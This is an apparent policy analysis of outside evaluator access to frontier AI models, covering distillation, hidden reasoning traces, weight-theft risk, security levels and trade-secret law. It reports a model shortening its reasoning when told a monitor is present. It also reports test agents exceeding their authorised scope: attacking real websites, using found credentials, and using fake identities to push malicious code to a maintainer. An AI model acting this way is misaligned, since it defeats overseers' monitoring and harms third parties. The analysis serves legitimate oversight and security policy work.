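It is also harder for developers to know who an evaluator is if a law opens access to a wide class of researchers. Anthropic said that copiers most often set up fraudulent accounts through security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up schemes. Developers would have a fair reason to require identity checks before giving such researchers anything beyond the ordinary product.

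### Hiding the reasoning from copiers

Developers' main defence is to hide the raw trace. Customers typically see a summary, while the trace travels back and forth in encrypted form so that the model can refer to it later in the conversation. Copiers found that they could get a model to decrypt and print its reasoning by changing earlier parts of a conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company's newest models now reject a request if anything before the hidden reasoning has changed, unless the customer agrees to drop that reasoning. On some models, only the account that created a trace, or a linked account, can reuse it, which makes stolen transcripts less useful. These safeguards do not protect raw traces that an evaluator holds as readable text.

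In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that copiers were harvesting around 90 to 99 percent less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, gave the same range for extracted reasoning tokens, quoting the company's figure of "10 to 100 times lower". According to O’Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026), OpenAI reported in November that its own testers' success rate in extracting hidden reasoning fell from 54.0% on GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% on GPT-6.2 Astra.

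These are large improvements in keeping traces hidden, but they do not measure how much ability copiers still gain. Anthropic can count only the copiers it detects. More importantly, Javaheri and colleagues found that student models trained on material rebuilt from summaries and answers performed about as well as those trained on the full traces, once both had gone through reinforcement learning, though they tested only small models on mathematics. By contrast, O'Shei reports that OpenAI found students learned more from exact traces than from summaries in coding and defensive security work, after only light reinforcement learning.

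The two results may be compatible. Full traces give a student model a better start, but a copier with enough computing power may be able to compensate for not having them. Hiding the traces would then mean that copying takes more computing power, but would not prevent it.

The case for withholding raw traces from evaluators depends largely on which result holds at the scale of frontier models. If summaries are nearly as good as traces, stealing an evaluator's traces gives a thief little more than it could get by paying for the product, and the objection to showing them is weak. If OpenAI's result holds up, evaluators' traces become more attractive to thieves as developers block copying through the product. OpenAI's tasks are closer to what rivals want to copy, so it seems safer to protect the traces as though they were valuable.

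Another defence alters a model's output so that it is less useful for training a copy. Javaheri and colleagues tested one such method, antidistillation sampling, and found that reinforcement learning repaired most of the damage to the copy unless the alteration was heavy enough to ruin the original model's answers too. They think it is more promising to look for suspicious patterns across many requests, although this is difficult when copiers spread their requests over many accounts.

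### Showing the reasoning to overseers

The same traces help people notice when a model is deceiving them or planning something it shouldn't. O’Shei objects to hiding them, arguing that ordinary customers pay for the reasoning and need it to stop an automated system before it does damage. Anthropic's new rule also disrupts legitimate software that edits or shortens earlier parts of a conversation.

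The conflict reached Congress in September 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to Altman on 9 September, citing a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the outside investigation by the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, and had given them data from only one week of the operation. He asked whether OpenAI had denied the investigators anything they requested, and whether they had seen the agents' logs for the whole period. He also asked why OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra after acknowledging that it was harder to monitor. He requested answers by 24 September.

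OpenAI does not appear to have replied to him publicly. On 31 August, it had answered an earlier letter from Representative Greg Casar, but Casar (2026) called the response insufficient because the company had not released the logs he asked for.

Blumenthal did not mention distillation, and his complaint about Astra concerns a different problem from hidden traces. The risk of copying gives a developer a reason to withhold reasoning that a model has written, whereas Astra often writes less of it in the first place. OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted by Gizmodo, reported a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and found that Astra could shorten its reasoning disproportionately when told that a monitor was present. OpenAI told Axios for *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) that it had not intended the model to write out its reasoning less often. TNW (2026) reported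 that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability". In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere had warned in a joint paper that the chance to monitor models by reading their reasoning was fragile.

When a model writes out its reasoning, developers can hide the trace from customers to guard against copying and still show it to evaluators under contract, as OpenAI has done. Independent researchers using ordinary accounts, however, can no longer see the raw reasoning or edit a conversation around it. As developers tighten these defences, outside oversight of a model's reasoning depends more on special access, so the risk of distillation is a poor reason to refuse that access to evaluators the developer has vetted.

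Special access to reasoning traces would not help evaluators study reasoning that the model never writes down. For that, they would need to examine the model's activations, which brings them closer to the weights.

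## Could outside access help a state steal model weights?

Outside access could help a state steal model weights if an evaluator holds a copy of them or has accounts that lead to the systems where the developer keeps them. An evaluator who only sends questions and reads the answers gives a spy very little help, because the answers contain far too little data to copy the model.

### Why stolen weights are worse than copied outputs

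Distillation reproduces only some of a model's abilities, whereas a thief who takes the weights gets the whole model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, pointed out that rebuilding a frontier model takes computing power, training data and good algorithms. Someone with the weights needs only the processors to run them and the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers, which the weights may reveal. RAND cited a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, and estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

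A stolen copy of a model runs without the filters, usage limits and account bans on the developer's servers, and the thief can train it to stop refusing requests.

A distiller also has to keep querying the model, which gives the developer chances to notice. But weight theft has to succeed only once. The developer can't undo it, and the thief can pass on as many copies as it likes.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that weights can also reveal some of the methods used to create them, so a thief would probably learn part of how the model was made.

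### RAND's security levels

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they had available, then defined five security levels (SL), each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. The table gives the definitions as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted them.

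| Level | Attacks it should stop | Rough resources of the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access |
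| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state infrastructure |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND said an SL4 system would "likely" stop most standard state operations, which the leading countries can mount more than 100 times a year. For SL5, the top level, it said only that one could plausibly make a similar claim.

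The study also listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine classes. Attackers can:

- run their own code on the company's machines
- use stolen or exposed credentials
- break the system that controls access
- go around that system, for example through a less protected copy
- exploit weaknesses specific to AI, including extracting a model through its outputs
- eavesdrop, or reach networks that the company has cut off from the internet
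- enter the building or tamper with equipment
- go through suppliers
- bribe, blackmail or plant people

Evaluators could add to several of these risks because they may hold credentials, copies and privileged information, and a state can bribe or threaten their staff. The experts RAND consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant threat. They disagreed more about what the most capable states could do, and many said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they know about never become public.

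The leading developers seem to be about halfway up the scale. *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3 in 2026 and noted that Anthropic had adopted some measures associated with SL4. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run and limits how much data can leave its network, but SL4 requires the hardware to enforce that limit.

In December, the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, but their account fits the earlier estimate. Both companies have been recruiting from US intelligence to counter state espionage, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

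If a capable state can probably steal weights directly from the developer, keeping evaluators out does little to stop it, which weakens the objection to outside access for now. But the objection will get stronger as developers improve their security. Once a company reaches SL4, an evaluator with SL2 security and a copy of the weights would be the obvious target. A law could sensibly tie the security it requires of evaluators to the developer's own level and to the depth of access, so that an evaluator reading transcripts does not need the defences of an intelligence agency.

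### Which kinds of access raise which risks

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to match access to risk. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote it for RUSI, a British defence think tank, after consulting 39 experts, including staff of AI companies and evaluators. Google supported the project.

In their Access-Risk Matrix, a high rating means the access is a primary means of attack, without which the attack would be much harder. Medium means the access gives real help, and low means it contributes little or only indirectly. A dash means they gave no rating.

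| What the evaluator can reach | Model theft | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts its purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions and answers | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, reading | High | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, writing | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
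| System settings | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Connected tools | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

The matrix also covers two risks that the table omits: rebuilding the developer's methods, and using the model to do real-world harm.

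Hurel and colleagues rank write access, the ability to change a model's internals, as the riskiest kind of access overall. Someone with it can remove the model's safeguards or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Such changes stay in the weights and affect everyone who later uses that copy, whereas a trick that gets past a model's refusals stops working when the session ends.

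The danger therefore depends on which copy of the model the evaluator can change. A backdoor in the version that customers use could be disastrous, but fine-tuning a separate copy, which the developer keeps on its own servers and deletes afterwards, can't affect customers. Evaluators usually want this second kind of access, and the RUSI paper recommends "sandboxed fine-tuning" as one of its controls.

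For theft alone, read access is a greater risk than write access, because a thief wants to take the weights, not alter them. But the high rating covers both an evaluator who reads a few activations and one who can open the whole weight file, and only the second can simply copy the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) makes the distinction more clearly by describing "de facto white-box" access, in which an evaluator can run any computation on the model without copying its parameters.

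The RUSI paper gives theft through questions and answers a medium rating, but it counts distillation as model theft. Its entry for this kind of access lists distillation and misuse of the interface to replicate a model, so the rating is not evidence that a spy could obtain the weights by asking questions.

### Stolen credentials and accounts that stay open

Two weaknesses apply to almost the whole matrix. An attacker can steal an evaluator's credentials, and an evaluator's access can stay active after the work ends. Both make other attacks easier, whatever the evaluator was originally allowed to do.

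The RUSI paper cites a 2025 case in which attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The attackers used the tokens to enter those databases, take large volumes of data and look for more credentials. A developer that trusts an evaluator's account faces a similar problem, because even excellent security may admit someone using stolen but valid credentials.

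Access to computing infrastructure is the only kind rated high for both weaknesses. Hurel and colleagues describe it as the hardest kind to detect and revoke. Someone who gets onto the machines that run a model may be able to set up another way in before the developer closes the original account.

The recommended controls are mostly familiar, including hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, searches for dormant accounts, and an assessment of each evaluator's security before it gets access. The paper does not test how well these controls work against a state, and it warns that its ratings are only indicative. It also leaves out access by government regulators, which is a serious gap for a debate about mandated access.

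### How much could leave through a model's answers?

A rough calculation shows why the form of access matters so much. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, and each takes up one byte:

1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 terabyte

Now suppose an evaluator collects 100 million output tokens, which would be 20,000 transcripts of 5,000 tokens each. If the model's vocabulary has about 100,000 entries, each token can carry at most about 17 bits, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. The total is then

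100,000,000 × 17 bits = 1.7 billion bits ≈ 212 megabytes

The data an evaluator receives in one evaluation is equal in size to about 0.02% of the weight file, so receiving a terabyte would take about 4,700 evaluations. A thief could shrink the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, but one evaluation would still carry only about 0.04% of them.

Even these percentages far overstate what a thief could take, because they assume that every token carries stolen data. Ordinary answers to test questions do not copy out the weight file. To hide pieces of the file in the answers, an attacker would first need control of the developer's servers, which would be a much more serious security problem than the evaluator's account.

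The calculation is much less reassuring for deeper access, such as access to logits or gradients. A model with a hidden size of 4,096 produces at least 4,096 independent numbers for each token, and its full logits carry roughly that much information. At two bytes per number, 100 million tokens would produce about 820 gigabytes, nearly the size of the model. A full gradient has one number for every weight, so a single gradient can be as large as the weight file.

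Turning the numbers back into weights may still be hard for evaluators. Logits alone reveal little beyond the last layer. But size no longer rules out theft, so a developer that grants white-box access has good reason to keep activations and gradients on its own servers and release only the results, such as a deception detector's score.

The size of the file also gives developers time to catch a thief. If the servers holding the weights could send out only one megabyte per second, sending a terabyte would take more than 11 days. An evaluator's 212 megabytes of text would take less than four minutes, so the limit would hardly affect ordinary testing. A spy could still take the terabyte over a year at about 32 kilobytes per second, which might be hard to spot, and forgotten accounts are dangerous partly because they give a spy that much time.

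### When evaluators hold copies or accounts

A leading model has already leaked through outside researchers. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers. The complete model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, where any state could download it without having to steal it. Hurel and colleagues blame inadequate protections, along with human and technical errors. RAND cited the case as an example of an irreversible leak.

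LLaMA is strong evidence against handing out weight files, but weak evidence against letting people test a model on the developer's servers. Every extra copy gives a thief another place to try. Suppose a state has a 5% chance each year of stealing the weights from the developer, and a 10% chance of stealing them from each of four evaluators that hold their own copies. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

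1 − 0.95 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 38%

The figures are invented, but they show how a few less secure copies can outweigh the developer's spending on its own defences. If the evaluators hold no copies, the 10% chances disappear, but attackers may still be able to use the evaluators' accounts to get into the developer's systems.

The breach of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows how an outsider's account can let in unauthorized users. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported, based on documents and a person familiar with the matter, that a handful of people in a private online forum reached the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web.

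According to Fortune (2026), the group used one member's contractor access and guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Two days after Bloomberg's story, Fortune reported that the group still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its core systems were affected.

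The basic facts are well supported, since Bloomberg saw the model in use and Anthropic did not deny the report. The group used the model but did not take its weights. Anthropic could end that access by closing the route, but this would not help if the weights had been stolen. It is more worrying that the group combined a contractor's legitimate access with a leak from a different company. The RUSI matrix would lead one to expect both problems, and a state would be far more patient than a few forum members.

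Embedded evaluators create the same problem inside the developer's own systems. Tlaie and Farrell wrote in March 2025 that on-site evaluation was the preferred format but was not feasible at the time. METR and Apollo Research are now embedding staff at developers, and a state operation with 100 people and a year to work might find one of those staff members an easier target than a server.

Developers can make an outside evaluator much less useful to a spy by withholding access to the weight file, which most work with a model doesn't require. An evaluator who reviews internal safety tests needs documents, transcripts and perhaps a way to query unreleased models. If the evaluator's account can't reach the servers that store the weights, a thief who steals the evaluator's laptop still has to break through another set of defences. Developers should apply the same rule to their own staff, most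 of whom don't need the file either.

The public record has no confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier developer's weights through an evaluator. Such operations rarely come to light, so this is only mildly reassuring. The extraction that NSA, CISA and FBI described in September 2026 as "likely with Chinese government awareness" was distillation through customer access.

### Incidents in evaluators' test environments

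In the summer of 2026, evaluators lost control of several tests of models' hacking skills. These tests usually take place in a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has permission to attack. The models went beyond the simulation and acted on the real internet.

The fullest account is the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. The institute ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions that the institute had not authorized. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

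In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

No agent broke out of the sandbox, the environment that separates a test from the institute's other systems. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full abilities. The agents went beyond the simulated network that they had permission to attack. OpenAI (2026) explained that the instructions listed the networks in scope and some systems out of scope, but did not cover how the agents could use the open internet.

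On 28 July, the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour, it had stopped the runs and isolated the machines, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so only its general security monitoring caught the behaviour. It is now adding live monitoring of tests and tighter controls on internet access.

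Another failure happened at Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI. Irregular meant to run its tests offline and told the models they had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake gave them one. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. The model attacked the real website and used credentials it found to operate the site. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. It paused the evaluations, added safeguards, and said the problems were no longer active. The people affected were also notified.

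Irregular is an experienced specialist whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. It still left a test connected to the internet, which suggests that evaluators on any approved list would need regular technical checks as well as good references.

Meta similarly disclosed in August that a model it was developing had reached the internet and hacked another organisation's system because an independent testing company had misconfigured its environment, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report reproduced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. The report does not name the tester or explain how the incident was contained. Irregular had told OpenAI about related incidents involving other developers, so the two cases may be connected.

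In all three cases, a model got out of its test environment. None of the accounts describes stolen weights, so developers can't fairly cite the incidents as proof that evaluators lose models. The incidents are still relevant to weight security because the weaknesses were an open connection, a wrong setting and late detection. If an evaluator had kept a weight file on a network like that, three days would have been enough to send out a terabyte at about four megabytes per second. A transfer that large might have triggered an alert sooner, but that isn't certain enough to rely on.

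Developers' own environments have failed too, as OpenAI's Hugging Face incident showed. In August, OpenAI announced isolated test environments for Astra and monitoring of its agents during training and evaluation. It also said it would review how it agrees with outside testers on internet access, isolation, credentials, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test. A law could require terms like these before an evaluator gets access to a model without its safeguards, and could hold the developer's own tests to the same standard.

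## Does trade secret law let a developer refuse access?

A developer can refuse a voluntary request for access without giving a reason. But when a valid statute requires access, trade secret law gives the developer no general right to refuse, in either the United States or the European Union. That law protects companies from people who wrongfully acquire or use their secrets, and an official acting under a valid statute is not doing that. American developers have a better argument under the Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it.

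### What counts as a trade secret

In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets companies sue over stolen secrets in federal court. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value because people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means.

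The EU's Directive 2016/943, which member states had to write into national law by June 2018, has a very similar test. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with such information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A combination of well-known parts can qualify if the precise combination is not generally known.

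A frontier model's weights and training recipe easily pass both tests. The answers a developer sells to any paying customer do not pass, but the raw reasoning traces it hides might. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, the law researcher Hattingh (2025) lists other things that could qualify, including system prompts, research ideas, knowledge of what doesn't work, and the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability.

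Test results are harder to classify. The definitions require that a rival could gain something from knowing the information, so a finding that a model deceives its users is not a trade secret merely because it may embarrass the developer. The details of how the developer ran the test are more likely to qualify.

A trade secret keeps its legal protection when its owner shares it in confidence. Companies routinely share secrets with their own staff, and an evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement is in much the same position. Protection ends if the owner reveals the information to people who have no duty to keep it secret, and publication ends it permanently.

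### What trade secret law forbids

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act lets owners sue for misappropriation, which means acquiring a secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it in breach of a duty. Improper means include theft, bribery, deception and electronic espionage, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. xAI's suit against OpenAI failed because xAI could not plausibly allege that OpenAI itself had misappropriated its secrets.

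The Act also exempts otherwise lawful activity by federal, state and local government. Drug makers tested this exception when they challenged an Oregon law on drug prices, arguing that the federal Act overrode the state's power to publish their trade secrets. The trial court rejected that argument, as Judge Koh (2025) recounted in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*.

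Another provision protects individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An embedded evaluator who found evidence of a crime could therefore report it to the authorities without liability under trade secret law, although the developer might still try to sue for breach of contract.

The European directive is even more explicit. It leaves intact any EU or national rule that requires companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, to the public or to authorities in the public interest. It also bars claims against people exercising freedom of expression and against people who reveal a secret to expose misconduct or illegal activity, if they acted to protect the general public interest. Its preamble says the directive should not create any exclusive right to the information it protects.

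Trade secret law is better suited to punishing misuse of access than to preventing access. An evaluator who lawfully acquires a training method under an access statute and then passes it to a rival has broken a duty of confidence. The developer can sue the evaluator, and the rival too if it knew or should have known where the method came from. These claims may be difficult to prove, as xAI found.

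### Why a promise of secrecy mattered in *Monsanto*

The constitutional argument begins with the US Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*. Pesticide makers had to send health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they could sell their products. Monsanto sued after Congress changed the law in 1978 to let the agency publish much of this data and use it when considering rivals' applications.

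The Court held that trade secrets recognised by state law are property, so the government may have to pay if it takes them. Whether it had taken Monsanto's trade secrets depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it handed over the data, and that changed as the law changed.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | Federal law on secrecy at the time | Would later publication be a taking? |
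| --- | --- | --- |
| Before October 1972 | No express promise | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | An explicit guarantee of confidentiality for trade secrets, with limits on using them for rivals' applications | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Advance notice that the agency could publish and use the data | No |

In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, the company's takings claim depended on whether the government had promised to keep its data confidential. Monsanto had no claim over the earliest data, even though nobody had warned it about publication, because pesticides had long been a subject of public concern and regulation. It had no claim over the latest data because it knew the terms when it chose to apply for registration.

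The Court left the law standing and lifted the lower court's order against enforcing it, because Monsanto could claim compensation from the federal government afterwards. A developer with a successful takings argument may therefore receive money but still be unable to withhold the information. Hattingh incorrectly writes that the Court struck down part of the law.

### Why the Massachusetts tobacco law fell

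A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists if doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for New England, blocked the law in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002).

Massachusetts had never promised secrecy, so on a narrow reading of *Monsanto* the companies should have lost. According to Hattingh, the court found that they had a reasonable expectation of secrecy because the law had traditionally let tobacco companies keep their ingredients secret. The lead opinion also rejected the idea that the companies had accepted publication by choosing to sell cigarettes in the state. Unlike a pesticide maker, which got a registration in return for its data, the tobacco companies got only permission to continue a business that was already legal.

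Monsanto had no express promise of confidentiality for the data it submitted before 1972, and Philip Morris had none for its recipes. The courts reached opposite results because the pesticide industry had a history of regulation and the tobacco industry had a history of being left alone by regulators. Frontier AI has very little history of either kind, so supporters and opponents of mandated access can both cite these cases.

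### xAI's challenge to California's training data law

California's AB 2013 is the first AI law to seriously test the trade secret argument. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data on 12 topics. The topics include the sources and size of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. The law covers models released since the start of 2022 and has no exception for trade secrets.

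xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and published a limited summary the next day. In its *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it asked the court to stop the state from enforcing the law against it while the case went on. The company says its secrets are the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods for cleaning and refining them. A rival who learned the sources could go and get the same data. To show that it protects this information, xAI pointed to confidentiality agreements, need-to-know access that expires, and simulated security breaches.

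xAI argues that the law takes its property in two ways:

- **A per se taking** is an outright appropriation, for which the government must pay whatever its reasons. xAI contends that a trade secret consists of the right to exclude others from knowing it, so a law that forces publication takes the whole thing.
- **A regulatory taking** is a rule that interferes with property so severely that fairness requires payment. Courts weigh the economic damage, the character of the government's action, and the owner's reasonable expectations when it invested.

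Its other claims are that the law compels speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and that it is too vague.

The per se claim is unlikely to succeed. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no case in which a trade secret owner has won on that theory. xAI's appeal is also in the Ninth Circuit, which treated the drug makers' claim against Oregon as a regulatory taking claim. It found that none of the three factors favoured them, at least in a challenge to the law as a whole. Oregon could publish trade secrets in the public interest but had never done so, though companies had made 4,865 trade secret claims by May 2020. Even the judge who would have struck down part of the law on free speech grounds agreed with the court on the takings claim. He reasoned that Oregon's trade secret laws had long contained a public interest exception,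 so nobody could reasonably expect absolute protection there.

The regulatory claim depends mostly on dates. xAI began developing models in March and April 2023, and the governor signed AB 2013 in September 2024. Grok-1 and Grok-2 came out before the signing, and Grok-3 and Grok-4 came out after it. Under the reasoning in *Monsanto*, xAI has a weak claim over data it assembled for the later models, because it knew the rule and kept selling in California. Its claim over data for the first two models is stronger, because it had already released them and could no longer avoid the law by staying out of the market.

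Hattingh doubts even this, because AI regulation was just beginning when xAI invested and the company should have expected more of it. That seems too quick, since if companies must always expect rules where none yet exist, no new industry could have a reasonable expectation of secrecy, and *Reilly* suggests otherwise.

xAI also has to show that a high-level summary would reveal something valuable. Hattingh gives the example of a new technique for filtering data, but a developer can disclose that it filters its data without describing the technique. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries, which makes it harder to believe that compliance would ruin a company.

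Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request for the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he faulted its "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI conceded that many developers' datasets overlap but argued that the differences matter. It never alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle.

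Under the ruling, a developer that objects to access must identify the secret precisely enough to separate it from what everyone in the field knows. It need not publish the secret, since courts can take evidence under seal. xAI itself cited an order protecting OpenAI's training data as proof that such data is secret. That order came from a copyright suit brought by authors, whose lawyers could inspect the data under restrictions, so it is also an example of compelled access that preserved secrecy.

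xAI's free speech claim came closer to succeeding. Judge Bernal wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026), but an injunction required a likelihood of success.

xAI appealed. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. The company argued in its briefs that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals, and California answered that it still hadn't identified a specific secret. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. For now, developers must comply, and the trial court has paused its proceedings. The appeal concerns only temporary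 relief, so a ruling for either side would not finally settle the constitutional claims. Lawyers still worry that it could undermine other disclosure laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, which notes that the company is now called SpaceXAI.

The Supreme Court could change the rules before the case is over. The drug makers have asked it to review the Oregon decision, arguing that the Ninth Circuit wrongly treated working in a regulated industry as giving up any expectation of secrecy (Bloomberg Law, *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets*, 2026). xAI filed a brief in that case in March 2026. In June, the Court asked the federal government for its opinion (Scherer, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*, 2026). A ruling for the drug makers would help AI developers considerably,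 because AI was not highly regulated when most of them started.

### Who decides in Europe

European developers can't rely on the American takings cases, but the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to conduct a business. Lawmakers may limit both rights in the public interest if the limits are proportionate. A developer could therefore argue that an access rule demands more than its purpose requires, but would find it much harder to argue that no authority may see the secret at all.

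In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, considered a company's attempt to withhold its methods. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. She asked how the system had reached that result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people subject to such decisions demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet gave her little information, partly because it claimed trade secrecy.

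The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. This removes some of the conflict, because a useful explanation may reveal less of the secret than disclosing the algorithm would.

If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person may see. The judges also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret, because a member state can't fix the result of that weighing in advance.

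The ruling interprets a right that individuals have over automated decisions about themselves, so it doesn't give safety evaluators a right to examine frontier models. The EU's AI rules also have their own confidentiality provisions. The Court's reasoning is still relevant to mandated access, because the Court would not let the company judge its own claim of secrecy and required it to show the secret to someone who could reject that claim.

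### Is confidential access on firmer legal ground than publication?

American and European law both make it easier to defend a rule that gives a regulator confidential access than one that requires publication, mainly because confidential access preserves the secret. Suppose a training method is worth $100 million to its owner, the figure Amodei used. Publication would destroy most of that value. If a regulator reads about the method in confidence, and there is a 1% chance that it leaks, the expected loss is $1 million. An American court weighing economic damage would have a much smaller loss to consider, and a European court would find it easier to call the rule proportionate.

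Free speech law supports the same conclusion. In the Ninth Circuit, a requirement to report to the government faces the strictest review only if it compels a political or ideological statement, according to Part of the Appeal's *What you don't know can hurt you*. Judge Bernal treated AB 2013 differently because it makes companies speak directly to the public. He applied a milder test only after finding that the summaries were probably commercial speech. Hattingh, who defends AB 2013, concedes that disclosure to regulators might serve some of the law's purpose.

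The strongest contrary argument builds on xAI's claim that the right to exclude is the property. If so, a developer loses property as soon as the state forces it to admit an outsider, even one who discloses nothing. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) gives this argument some support. California had let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, and the Supreme Court held that this was a per se taking. An embedded evaluator might need to work in a developer's offices for months. On this view, a law that requires developers to admit embedded evaluators is more vulnerable to a takings challenge than one that requires them to post a summary on their websites.

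In the same decision, the Court explained that the government may generally require access for reasonable health and safety inspections, such as pesticide inspections, as a condition of a licence, permit or registration. But frontier developers in the United States don't formally need a licence to sell their models, so a state would have to argue that permission to do business is itself the benefit given in exchange for access. The Supreme Court rejected a version of that argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where the government had required growers to set aside part of their raisin crop. It distinguished *Monsanto* on the ground that raisins, unlike the pesticides in that case, are not dangerous.

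A model that can help someone break into a computer network looks more like the pesticide. Even so, a law that requires developers to register frontier models and accept inspection as a condition of registration would be legally safer than an order that only requires them to admit evaluators. An order to send documents to a regulator would be safer still, because nobody would enter the developer's premises.

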